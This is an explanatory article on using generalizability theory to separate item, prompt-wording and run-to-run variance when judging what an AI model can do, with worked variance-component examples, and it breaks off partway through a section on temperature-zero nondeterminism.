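# Separating prompt, sampling and item variance in claims about what an AI model can do

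## Why one test of a model is a sample

People test an AI model by giving it a task and scoring its answer, then draw a conclusion much broader than that one answer, such as that the model can or cannot do arithmetic with dates. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, deals with this step from a few observations to a broad claim. In this theory, each observation is a sample from the many the tester could have made, and its methods estimate how much the result would have changed if the tester had made different ones.

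Suppose two people want to know whether a chatbot can count the days between two dates. One types "How many days are there from 3 March to 19 July?" and gets the right number. The other types "days between 28 February 2024 and 5 April 2025, inclusive" and gets a wrong one. They post screenshots as proof of opposite conclusions about whether the model can do date arithmetic, though both believe they asked the same model the same question.

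Their tests may have differed in at least four respects. First, each saw a single run, meaning one fresh answer. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe how a language model produces an answer in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* The model computes a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and a separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, often at random. The same question can therefore produce a different answer a minute later.

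The wording also differed, since one person wrote a full sentence and the other a fragment. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, points out that changes of format alter a model's responses even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or reordering the worked examples before the question can have this effect.

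The two people also chose different questions, or items, to represent the whole ability. The second pair of dates spans a leap day, and the first does not. Finally, they may have reached different versions of the system under one product name. Commercial services surround a model with filters and standing instructions, and Harding and Sharadin note that users cannot see much of this. A company can change any of it between one person's test and the next.

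The scoring is also uncertain, since "inclusive" leaves some room for argument about the right number. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and errors in reading off the answer among the reasons a model may fail a single item. It treats such a failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

Chance alone can make two tests of the same model disagree. If a model gets a certain question right in 70% of runs, and two people each ask it that question once, in the same words, on the same day, they will get opposite results with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. To settle the disagreement with more testing, the tester has to know which source of variation is large. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement among the graders.

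### Variance and standard error

Variance is the usual measure of how widely a set of results spreads. It is the average of the squared distances between each result and the mean. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model is right in 70% of runs, the mean is 0.7. Right answers lie 0.3 above it and wrong ones 0.7 below, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any pass rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

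The standard error is the typical distance between the average in a sample and the average that unlimited testing would give. For n independent runs it equals √(variance/n), so halving it takes four times as many runs. With a variance of 0.21, the standard error for one run is 0.46, which is too large to be much use when the average must lie between 0 and 1. It falls to 0.20 with five runs and about 0.05 with a hundred.

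The formula reflects only the conditions that varied in the sample. A hundred runs of the March-to-July question estimate the pass rate on that question, in that wording, to within a few percentage points, but they do almost nothing to reduce the uncertainty about other pairs of dates. The small standard error is therefore correct for that one question, but it understates the uncertainty in the broader claim that the model can do date arithmetic.

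### From one error term to several

Classical test theory, the older approach in educational testing, has no good place for that distinction. It writes an observed score as

X = T + E,

where T is the person's true score and E is error. Everything that might have made the score come out differently goes into E: the choice of questions, the examiner, the day. Generalizability theory began as an attempt to take E apart. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) recast reliability, the consistency of a measurement, as the adequacy with which one can generalize from one observation to a universe of observations. That work dealt with one source of error at a time. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended it to several. A 1972 monograph by the same three with Harinder Nanda, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*,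 gave the theory its full form. Most researchers date it from that book, according to Brennan and Liao (2020), in *Generalizability Theory References*, although the research behind it belongs mainly to the 1960s and one could trace the roots to the 1920s.

Gleser and colleagues explain the vocabulary with the example of weighing a person. An investigator weighs someone at 11 in the morning, on the machine in Dr. King's office, with Nurse Thompson reading the dial. Any suitable observer, any machine of that type and any hour of the day would have been acceptable. Time, machine and observer are facets, a facet being one kind of condition under which someone makes a measurement. The person on the scale is the object of measurement. The person's universe score is the average reading over all acceptable combinations of hour, machine and observer, and the theory is about how well one reading estimates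 that average.

In a test of an AI model, the model is the object of measurement, and the facets are items, prompt variants (wordings of an item that leave the task the same) and runs. Graders are another facet when scoring requires judgment. The boundary between the model and the test conditions is less obvious. Harding and Sharadin suggest a convention that counts whatever stays the same across all the evaluations as part of the model, and whatever varies as a background condition. Under this convention, a researcher who runs the bare model and changes the sampling settings is studying a different object from a customer who can reach it only through a company's website.

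Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, a review of the field, explain that "universe score" replaced "true score" because different investigators may generalize to different universes, so one observed score can stand for several different quantities. They quote the 1972 monograph's remark that a decision maker is "almost never interested" in the response to the particular questions, put by the particular tester, at the particular moment. The decision maker has to say which other questions, testers and moments would have served equally well, and that set is the universe of generalization. The two people with screenshots never stated theirs. If one meant everyday questions about dates within a year and the other meant any two dates in any calendar convention, their claims were about different universe scores and both could be true.

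A facet is random when the conditions tested stand for a larger set, and fixed when the claim covers only those conditions. Brennan's 1992 paper, *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, shows how much this choice matters with an invented writing test in which each person answers three essay questions and two raters mark every answer. If an investigator treats both questions and raters as random, because others would have served as well, the error variance is 0.12 and the standard error about 0.35. If a second investigator plans always to use the same three questions, and so treats them as fixed, the same data give an error variance of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.22. The error is smaller because the second investigator no longer claims anything about how people would do on other questions. Fixing every facet would make the error zero by definition, which Brennan dismisses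 as nonsensical. The equivalent for AI is the claim that a model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt on one occasion, which has no sampling error but interests hardly anyone.

The error in these figures is absolute error, the gap between the observed score and the universe score. It matters when judging whether a model can do something. Comparing two models involves a smaller error, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores.

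Designs differ in how the facets meet. In a crossed design every condition of one facet occurs with every condition of another, as when a tester tries each item in each wording. In a nested design each condition of one facet has its own separate set from the other. Brennan's example is an investigator who cannot afford to have every rater mark everything and so assigns different raters to each essay question. The screenshots amount to a nested design of the least informative sort, with one item, one wording and one run for each tester. Item, wording, run and possibly version all changed at once, and no analysis can recover their separate contributions. Had both people tried both pairs of dates in both styles of wording, several times each and on the same day, they would have had a small crossed design and could have begun to say what made the difference. (Runs remain nested even then, since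 the third run of one prompt has nothing in common with the third run of another.)

Crossing also exposes interactions, which are variation that appears only in combination. Shavelson and Webb recount a study of disaster survivors in which two interviewers each spoke to the same twenty people, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. The variance between survivors, which the study was meant to measure, was 1.84. The variance between the interviewers' general levels was only 0.49, but the interaction of survivor and interviewer was 1.82, almost as large as the variance between survivors. Each interviewer brought out more distress than the other in some survivors and less in others, so correcting for an interviewer's general harshness would not have removed this variation. The same kind of interaction occurs in AI testing when a prompt wording helps on some items and hurts on others.

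Numbers such as 1.84 and 1.82 are variance components. Each is the part of the total variance that comes from one source or one combination of sources. An investigator estimates them in a generalizability study, or G-study (the next section gives the steps), and then uses them in a decision study, or D-study, to judge how precise a given test will be. In an example from Gleser and colleagues, the publisher of a college aptitude test runs the G-study once, and admissions officers rely on it for years to judge how accurate applicants' scores are.

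This reasoning assumes that the conditions in the test are a random draw from the universe, which is seldom true in public arguments about AI. The conditions can differ in difficulty, which makes the assumption weaker than those of earlier theories, but they must not have been chosen for their results. People post screenshots because the answer was startling, so a collection of a hundred startling failures is a large sample from the wrong universe, and no formula for the standard error can correct for that.

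### Three readings of "can"

Even with an agreed universe, "the model can do X" is ambiguous. It may mean that the model succeeds at least once under some prompt, that it usually succeeds, or that it succeeds every time, or so nearly that one can stop checking. Each reading corresponds to a different calculation on p(w), the chance that the model succeeds in one run when the item has wording w.

A claim that a model succeeds "at least once" depends on the maximum of p(w) over all wordings, because one good prompt is enough. A claim that it "usually" succeeds depends on the mean of p(w) over the wordings in the universe of generalization, and over the items as well if the claim is about a whole ability. A claim that it succeeds "every time" depends on the chance that k runs in a row all succeed. If the runs are independent and share a pass rate p, that chance is pᵏ, and the chance of at least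 one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k runs fail.

With p = 0.7 and k = 5 the readings come apart.

| Reading of "can" | Calculation | Result at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in five runs | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 99.8% |
| Usually | mean pass rate | 70% |
| Every time in five runs | 0.7⁵ | 17% |

One could truthfully describe this model as almost certain to solve the problem or as very unlikely to get through a working week without a mistake. Which description matters depends on the use. Someone who can check answers easily, as a mathematician can when a computer verifies proofs, can discard the failures and rely on the 99.8% figure. Someone who wants to leave the model in charge of a payroll needs to know how likely it is to make no mistakes, which is at the other end of the table.

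The average also doesn't show how consistently a model passes each item. Two models could both score 70% on a large set of items, one because it has a 70% chance of passing each item, and the other because it always passes the same 70% of items and always fails the rest. If a tester picks an item at random and runs it five times, the first model has a 17% chance of passing all five runs and a 99.8% chance of passing at least one. For the second model, both chances are 70%, because every run of an item gives the same result. Extra attempts are therefore very useful with the first model but useless with the second, and a tester who runs each item only once cannot tell the two models apart.

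If the grading was sound, a single success shows that p(w) is above zero for some wording, which proves "at least once" regardless of any later failures. It only weakly supports "usually" and cannot establish "every time". A single failure refutes only the strictest form of "every time", in which p equals exactly 1, since even a model with a 99% pass rate sometimes fails. It is also some evidence of a lower pass rate, because a failure is seven times as probable from a model that succeeds in 30% of runs as from one that succeeds in 90%. But it does not refute "usually", and it is very weak evidence against "at least once", since the next run or another wording may succeed. The two people's screenshots therefore do not conflict, because the correct answer proved the "at least once" claim about one item and the wrong answer refuted the strictest "every time" claim about another.

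Almost anything satisfies "at least once" if the phrase is taken at face value. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance, however tiny, of producing any given proof or poem, but nobody would say that it can write proofs. A usable definition therefore needs a threshold above zero. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes models' reasoning, uses two thresholds. It treats success on a task as a statistical impossibility below a vanishingly small probability, and counts the task as reliably solved above a chosen level δ. The upper threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Tasks between the two thresholds have high variance, and people who test a model once each will contradict one another most often on these tasks.

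### Competence and performance

A failure can also mislead for reasons that have little to do with chance. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who judge machines by their mistakes have neglected it. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". When babies drop their toys, ignorance of gravity and clumsy hands explain it equally well. When psychologists replaced the toys with a puppet show, which requires no motor skill, infants stared longer at objects that floated without support.

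Sometimes a test subject still fails after testers remove an obstacle that might have explained the failure. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone describes a comparable case in machine vision. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which is trivial for people, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Unfamiliar labels or a mismatch in eyesight could not explain this result. In both cases, the conclusion rests on failure across conditions chosen to give the subject a fair chance of success, which is evidence that a single bad answer does not provide.

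For language models, the wording of the prompt is the most familiar obstacle of this sort. Harding and Sharadin point to the large gains from placing a few solved examples before the question or having the model write out its reasoning first, neither of which changes the model itself. They start from the definition they believe most practitioners have in mind: a model is able to do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X across a range of queries. In the terms used above, this takes a mean over items and then a maximum over prompts, so it combines "usually" and "at least once". (A later section covers what happens when an evaluator searches for that maximum.) They leave the required level of reliability open because it depends on what is at stake. With hate speech, a single set of circumstances in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

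They then argue that even reliable success is not enough, since a model can be right by coincidence. Their example is the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model can add. A model that has memorized the answers to a published test presents the same problem on a larger scale. So they add the condition that the model must succeed reliably in those cases where its output is best explained as directed at the task, which is what they mean, in a deliberately thin sense, by saying that it "tries". One way to check this is to alter the input. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but not if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of".

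Those two alterations correspond to two facets. Changing the number produces a new item, and changing the phrase produces a prompt variant. The two accounts differ on how to treat an answer that flips when the phrase changes. Generalizability theory counts the flip as prompt variance, and it lowers the average over the universe. Harding and Sharadin's protocol discards the answer as a case in which the model was not "trying", and scores the rest. Suppose a model faces 100 addition problems and its answer survives rewording on 40 of them, 38 of which it gets right. On the other 60 it is right half the time. The protocol gives 38 out of 40, or 95%, while the plain average gives 68 out of 100. The higher figure may be a fair estimate of a competence that better prompts could bring out, but a user who types questions in whatever words come to mind will get the lower one. Harding and Sharadin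 caution that the evidence weakens as the model "tries" on fewer queries, so anyone who reports the 95% should also report the 60 discarded answers.

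## Splitting the variance, step by step

In the simplest crossed design that separates the effects of item, wording and chance, one AI system answers every item in every prompt variant several times. Suppose a tester uses four items, three prompt variants and 30 runs per combination, and scores each of the 360 answers 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The invented results below are pass rates, so the 0.8 for item B under prompt 1 means that 24 of 30 answers were right.

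| Item | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

The overall pass rate is 0.5, and the tester wants to know how accurately this estimates the pass rate across all the items and prompts the test could have used.

### The model

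The analysis treats each score as a sum of five parts:

Xᵢₚᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bₚ + cᵢₚ + eᵢₚᵣ

Here Xᵢₚᵣ is the score on run r of item i with prompt p. The mean μ is the system's average over the whole universe of generalization, which is the universe score the tester wants to know. The item effect aᵢ is the system's average on item i over all prompts, minus μ. The prompt effect bₚ is the system's average with prompt p over all items, minus μ. The interaction cᵢₚ is what a particular pairing of item and prompt adds beyond those two effects. The run effect eᵢₚᵣ is a single answer's score minus the pass rate for its cell, where a cell is one combination of item and prompt.

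For item B under prompt 1, the row average is 0.1 above the overall mean and the column average is 0.125 above it, so adding both effects to the mean gives a predicted pass rate of 0.725. The actual rate is 0.8, which leaves an interaction of 0.075. A right answer in that cell has a run effect of 0.2, and a wrong one has −0.8.

If the items and prompts are independent random draws from their universes, the four effects are uncorrelated, and the variance of a sum of uncorrelated quantities is the sum of their variances. The mean μ is a constant and adds nothing. The variance of one answer to a random item in a random wording is therefore

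σ²(X) = σ²ᵢ + σ²ₚ + σ²ᵢₚ + σ²ᵣ

where the terms on the right are the variance components for items, prompts, their interaction and runs. With pass-or-fail scores, the variance within a cell is the familiar p(1 − p), and σ²ᵣ is its average over all cells. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter derives the equivalent sum for several models answering one set of items. Its derivation requires independent sampling, but the effects do not have to follow a bell curve.

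### From mean squares to components

The tester cannot read the components straight off the table, because the averages in it are noisy. The observed average for item A contains μ and A's own effect, but also the average of three prompt effects, three interactions and 90 run effects. The prompt effects do not matter for comparing items, since all four items appeared in the same three wordings. The interactions and run effects do matter, and they make the item averages look more spread out than the items really are. Over many such studies, the variance among the observed item averages would come to

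σ²ᵢ + σ²ᵢₚ/nₚ + σ²ᵣ/(nₚnᵣ)

on average, where nₚ is the number of prompts and nᵣ the number of runs per cell. To isolate σ²ᵢ, the tester has to subtract the other two terms.

Statisticians do the subtraction with mean squares. A mean square is the variance among a set of averages, multiplied by the number of answers behind each average. The item averages differ from 0.5 by 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.30. Dividing by 3, one fewer than the number of items, gives a variance of 0.10. Multiplying by the 90 answers behind each average gives a mean square of 9.0. The same steps for the prompt averages, with 120 answers behind each, give 1.875.

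For the interaction, the tester takes what is left in each cell after removing the item and prompt effects. The squares of these twelve remainders add up to 0.055. Dividing this sum by 3 × 2 = 6 and multiplying by 30 runs gives a mean square of 0.275. The mean square for runs is the average of p(1 − p) over the cells, 0.160, multiplied by 30/29 to correct for the finite number of runs, which gives 0.166.

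| Source | Mean square | Average value over many studies | Estimate of the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 9.000 | σ²ᵣ + nᵣσ²ᵢₚ + nₚnᵣσ²ᵢ | (9.000 − 0.275)/90 = 0.097 |
| Prompts | 1.875 | σ²ᵣ + nᵣσ²ᵢₚ + nᵢnᵣσ²ₚ | (1.875 − 0.275)/120 = 0.013 |
| Item × prompt | 0.275 | σ²ᵣ + nᵣσ²ᵢₚ | (0.275 − 0.166)/30 = 0.004 |
| Runs | 0.166 | σ²ᵣ | 0.166 |

The estimators in the fourth column follow from the third. The item line has the same terms as the interaction line plus nₚnᵣσ²ᵢ, so subtracting the interaction mean square from the item mean square and dividing by nₚnᵣ gives an estimate of σ²ᵢ. The other lines work the same way.

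Most software instead uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the components that best account for the data. When every cell has the same number of runs, the two methods normally agree. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares the scores different language models give the same material, relies on this equivalence. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, checked it on 7,200 simulated ratings and found the estimates identical to three decimal places. REML also works when some ratings are missing. Deleting 3% of the simulated ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

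### The share depends on the total

The four components add up to 0.279, and runs account for 59% of that, so chance is the largest source of variation in a single answer. Chance has little effect on the average of the whole table, because that average already includes 360 runs but only four items. Adding more runs would therefore do little to make the average more precise.

| Source | Component | Share of the variance of one answer | Contribution to the error variance of the table's mean | Share of that error variance |
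|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.097 | 35% | 0.097/4 = 0.0242 | 82% |
| Prompts | 0.013 | 5% | 0.013/3 = 0.0044 | 15% |
| Item × prompt | 0.004 | 1% | 0.004/12 = 0.0003 | 1% |
| Runs | 0.166 | 59% | 0.166/360 = 0.0005 | 2% |

Both columns of percentages are correct and come from the same data. Readers can't interpret a statement such as "prompts explain 5% of the variance" without knowing whether it refers to the variance of a single answer, of the mean of a particular test, or of the differences between models. The percentage can differ by a factor of ten or more among these. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a safety test in which run noise was a large component of the variance for individual items but less than 0.5% of the variance of the mean.

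The standard error of the table's mean is the square root of the summed contributions, or 0.17. A tester who treated the 360 answers as independent would get √(0.25/360), or 0.026, which is less than a sixth of that.

### Predicting the precision of another test

The division in the fourth column is the whole method of a D-study. For a planned test of one system with n′ᵢ items, n′ₚ prompts and n′ᵣ runs per cell (the primes distinguish the planned numbers from those in the G-study), the error variance of the mean is

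σ²ᵢ/n′ᵢ + σ²ₚ/n′ₚ + σ²ᵢₚ/(n′ᵢn′ₚ) + σ²ᵣ/(n′ᵢn′ₚn′ᵣ)

Each component shrinks as the test averages it over more conditions. Suppose the tester plans a larger test with 40 items from the same universe and has to choose between one wording and three.

| Term | 40 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 40 items, 3 prompts, 1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| Prompts | 0.0133 | 0.0044 |
| Item × prompt | 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 |
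| Runs | 0.0041 | 0.0014 |
| Standard error | 0.14 | 0.09 |

With a single prompt, about two-thirds of the error variance comes from the choice of wording, though prompts were only 5% of the variance of one answer. All 40 items share that wording, so a poor choice lowers the whole average. If the system scored 0.5 on this test, the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) would run from about 0.22 to 0.78. Adding items would not help much, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of √0.0133, or 0.12. Using three prompts, for a total of 120 answers, lowers the standard error to 0.09. Running one prompt three times would take the same number of answers but give a standard error of 0.13.

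Similar limits appear whenever a test includes only a few conditions of one facet. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates the limit for repeated runs of coding tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates it for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and a working loop.

The formula also gives a smaller standard error when the tester narrows the claim. If the system will only ever work with the one prompt in the 40-item test, the tester can treat that prompt as fixed, which removes the prompt term and lowers the standard error from 0.14 to 0.08. The tester can also treat the items as fixed if the claim covers only those items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute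 of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the particular questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test items), from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the four-item table, fixing both the items and the prompts leaves only the run term and a standard error of 0.02, compared with 0.17 when both are random.

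### Several models

When several models take the same test, the item effect splits into two parts. One part is common to all the models, because some items are hard for every one of them. The other part belongs to a particular model, which may do unusually well or badly on a given item. The prompt effect and the item-by-prompt interaction split in the same way. Adding a component for overall differences between models, σ²ₘ, brings the total to eight:

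σ²(X) = σ²ₘ + σ²ᵢ + σ²ₚ + σ²ᵢₚ + σ²ₘᵢ + σ²ₘₚ + σ²ₘᵢₚ + σ²ᵣ

The four-item table covers only one system, so its item component of 0.097 combines the items' general difficulty with that system's own strengths and weaknesses, and no analysis of the table can separate the two.

The difference matters for ranking, because the common effects cancel out when every model takes the same test, and only effects that differ between models can change the order. Relative error is the error in a model's standing among the others, and its variance is

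σ²ₘᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₘₚ/nₚ + σ²ₘᵢₚ/(nᵢnₚ) + σ²ᵣ/(nᵢnₚnᵣ)

In absolute error nothing cancels, so its variance includes the common effects as well:

relative error variance + σ²ᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₚ/nₚ + σ²ᵢₚ/(nᵢnₚ)

An invented dataset in Huebner and Lucht (2019), *Generalizability Theory in R*, shows how much relative and absolute error variance can differ. Six people answer the same four items. The variance component is 1.91 for people, 4.03 for items and 1.28 for the interaction (which here includes random noise). The relative error variance is 1.28/4, or 0.32, while the absolute error variance is (4.03 + 1.28)/4, or 1.33. Researchers often convert these into coefficients between 0 and 1 by dividing the variance between people by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Relative error gives the generalizability coefficient, here 0.86, and absolute error gives the index of dependability, here 0.59.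 Four items are therefore enough to rank these six people fairly well, but not to estimate accurately how much of the subject each person has mastered. With ten items, the coefficients rise to 0.94 and 0.78.

The common effects cancel only if the design is crossed. If each person answers a separate set of items, one person may get an easier set than another, and the relative error becomes as large as the absolute error. The same is true of two models if different people tested them, each with their own questions.

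A claim that one model can do something, or that it passes 80% of tasks of some kind, is about its level of performance. Such a claim needs the absolute error because it doesn't compare the model with another whose score would have shifted with it. The same applies to any fixed threshold, as *Same Text, Different Numbers* notes, because an easy test can put every model above the threshold without changing their order. The percentages on a leaderboard may therefore be poorly supported even when its ranking is very stable.

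Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in a public leaderboard for AI agents that covers nine benchmarks. The coefficient for levels was lower than the one for rankings on every benchmark, and on several the coefficient for levels stayed near zero no matter how many tasks they projected. They conclude that the data cannot support reliable absolute scores.

The coefficients for ranking complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking the underlying models, with harnesses counted as a source of error, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

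These coefficients depend on which models are tested, because the variance between models appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A set of very similar models will produce a low coefficient even if the test measures each of them accurately, and adding a few weak models will raise the coefficient without improving the test. With only one model, there is no variance between models, so the useful number is the standard error, which is in the same units as the score.

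### Too few runs, too few prompts

The calculations so far relied on 30 runs in every cell. Many tests have only one, which leaves no variation within a cell to measure. The interaction mean square then estimates the sum σ²ᵢₚ + σ²ᵣ. In the four-item example that sum is 0.169, and a tester with one run per cell could not know that nearly all of it was chance, because a wording that spoils a particular item looks the same as an unlucky answer.

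*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how models respond to altered prompts, used one run per item and alteration. Some of the variation in its prompt component may therefore come from the runs, so it presents that component as an upper bound. This doesn't affect predictions of the precision of another test with one run per item and alteration, because the D-study formula divides the prompt and run components by the same number. But a tester who wants to know whether extra runs would help has to separate the two.

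Estimates from few conditions are also unstable. In Kishore's simulated study, three language models graded 120 short texts on a scale of 0 to 5 with four versions of the instructions. The estimated variance component for the instructions was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. For the models it was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The 7,200 ratings did not narrow these intervals, because the study had only four versions of the instructions and three models. Kishore suggests using six to ten versions, which take little effort to write.

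The four-item table has the same weakness. Its components add up to 0.279, but the variance of a score that can only be 0 or 1 is never above 0.25. The estimators are correct on average over many studies, but they can give impossible values in a single study, especially one with only four items and three prompts. The projected standard errors are uncertain for the same reason. The projection for the 40-item test with one prompt is 0.14, but it would be 0.12 if the true prompt component were half the estimate and 0.18 if it were double.

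Sometimes the estimate of a component is negative, even though a variance can't be negative. If item B's pass rates had been in the opposite order (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), the prompt averages would be almost equal (0.525, 0.5 and 0.475). The prompt mean square would fall to 0.075, and the interaction mean square would rise to 0.875. The estimate of the prompt component would then be (0.075 − 0.875)/120, or about −0.007.

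Analysts usually replace the negative number with zero. In this version of the table, changing the wording doubles the pass rate on item B and cuts it by four-fifths on item C, so the zero does not mean that wording has no effect. The effect is now counted in the interaction component, which rises from 0.004 to 0.024.

Shavelson and Webb listed unstable and negative estimates among the theory's known problems in 1981. Bayesian methods avoid negative estimates by starting from a prior assumption about the plausible size of each component, and they report a range instead of a single figure. But they cannot make up for missing data. Hardy and colleagues analyzed a coding benchmark on which models had run in only two harnesses. Their estimate of the harness's share of the variance was 7%, 10%, 25%, 26% or 65%, depending on which of five methods they used. They advise trying several methods and,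 if the results differ on which facet matters most, concluding that the question cannot be answered from that benchmark.

### Pass-or-fail scores

The model adds effects together without limiting the total, but a pass rate has to stay between 0 and 1. For item A under prompt 1, the item and prompt effects give a pass rate of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.125, or 1.025, and the interaction term has to lower it to 1.0. The model also uses a single run variance for all cells, although the actual variance ranges from zero in that cell to 0.25 for item C under the same prompt.

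Some of what looks like an interaction may come from the scale. Switching from prompt 2 to prompt 3 lowers the pass rate by 0.1 on item A and by 0.2 on item B, so the new wording seems to have twice the effect on B. But the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor of 2.25 on both items, from 9 to 4 on A and from 1.5 to 0.67 on B.

A logistic mixed model uses this scale. It applies the sum of effects to the logarithm of the odds:

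log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + aᵢ + bₚ + cᵢₚ

It then treats each answer as a weighted coin toss that comes up right with probability p. Predicted pass rates can no longer fall outside 0 to 1, and the run variance depends only on p instead of being the same everywhere.

The change of scale can greatly alter the shares. On a benchmark of scientific programming where every model scored below 10%, Hardy and colleagues attributed 24% of the variance to items with a linear model and 77% with a logistic one. They argue that linear models applied to pass-or-fail data overstate the residual noise and understate the named facets. That is a fair warning about shares, but the linear components are still useful for some purposes. A tester who wants the standard error of an average pass rate needs the variance of actual passes and failures, including the coin-toss part, and the mean squares estimate that variance.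 The logistic model is better suited to very high or low pass rates, to uneven data and to testing whether a wording affects some items more than others. In Messing's analysis of a multiple-choice benchmark, items were by far the largest component with either model.

NIST's researchers used logistic mixed models to analyze 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and success varied more between questions. On problems about whether an argument was valid, success varied less between questions and more between attempts at the same question. The averages did not show this difference. The method needs additional assumptions about the data, but NIST says it also offers ways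 to check some of them.

Item response theory, which test publishers developed separately, has much the same form. In its simplest version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Fuller versions also give each item a discrimination parameter, which measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Eckes, a researcher in language testing, points to work by Choi and Wilson that joins item response theory and generalizability theory in a logistic mixed model, and notes that people commonly regard the two as diverging traditions.

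Ability in this sense differs from a pass rate. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail on items with different discriminations. Two people who accept the same data may therefore still disagree about what a model "can do", because one means the proportion of tasks it completes and the other means its place on an estimated scale.

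### Are the prompts a random sample?

A more basic objection to all of these calculations is that the formulas treat prompts as random draws from a universe of possible prompts, but nobody has a list of that universe to draw from. Testers write a few wordings themselves, copy them from earlier work or ask a language model for paraphrases. On this view, a standard error that includes σ²ₚ describes random sampling of prompts that never took place.

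The usual reply replaces random sampling with a weaker condition, exchangeability. The prompts in a set are exchangeable if, before seeing any results, the tester has no reason to expect one to do better than another, so swapping their labels would not change the tester's expectations. The prompts in the test can then stand for others that meet the same description, even if they were not drawn at random. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, quote a similar standard from educational testing, which defines the universe of generalization as the domain for which the observed performances can plausibly be regarded as "a random or representative sample".

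The reply works only if the tester specifies the set of wordings. Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Kishore recommends settling the task first, then varying features that should not matter, such as the order of the instructions, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent before collecting data. Without such rules, a tester could get almost any value for the prompt component by choosing the wordings, because paraphrases that change the task inflate it and nearly identical ones hide it.

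Two testers can therefore get different prompt components for the same model without either making a mistake, because they have described different sets of prompts. Assuming exchangeability resolves the objection for claims about a stated kind of wording, such as plain requests for the same answer in the same format, but it does not support claims about prompts in general.

The condition is hardest to defend when the tester already expects some variants to do better. A prompt a developer has tuned for months is not exchangeable with one a user typed in a hurry. Messing counts different harnesses as prompt variants, but testers will usually expect a model to do better with a harness that lets it run code and check its work. It is safer to treat such harnesses as fixed and report a separate result for each.

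## Variation between runs of the same prompt

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance affects the choice of each token in an answer. The software divides every token's score by T, raises e to that power, and rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are only two candidate tokens and the first scores one point higher, the software picks the first 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and more than 99% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, it just picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

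### Why answers still differ at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the many additions behind a model's token scores can change those scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

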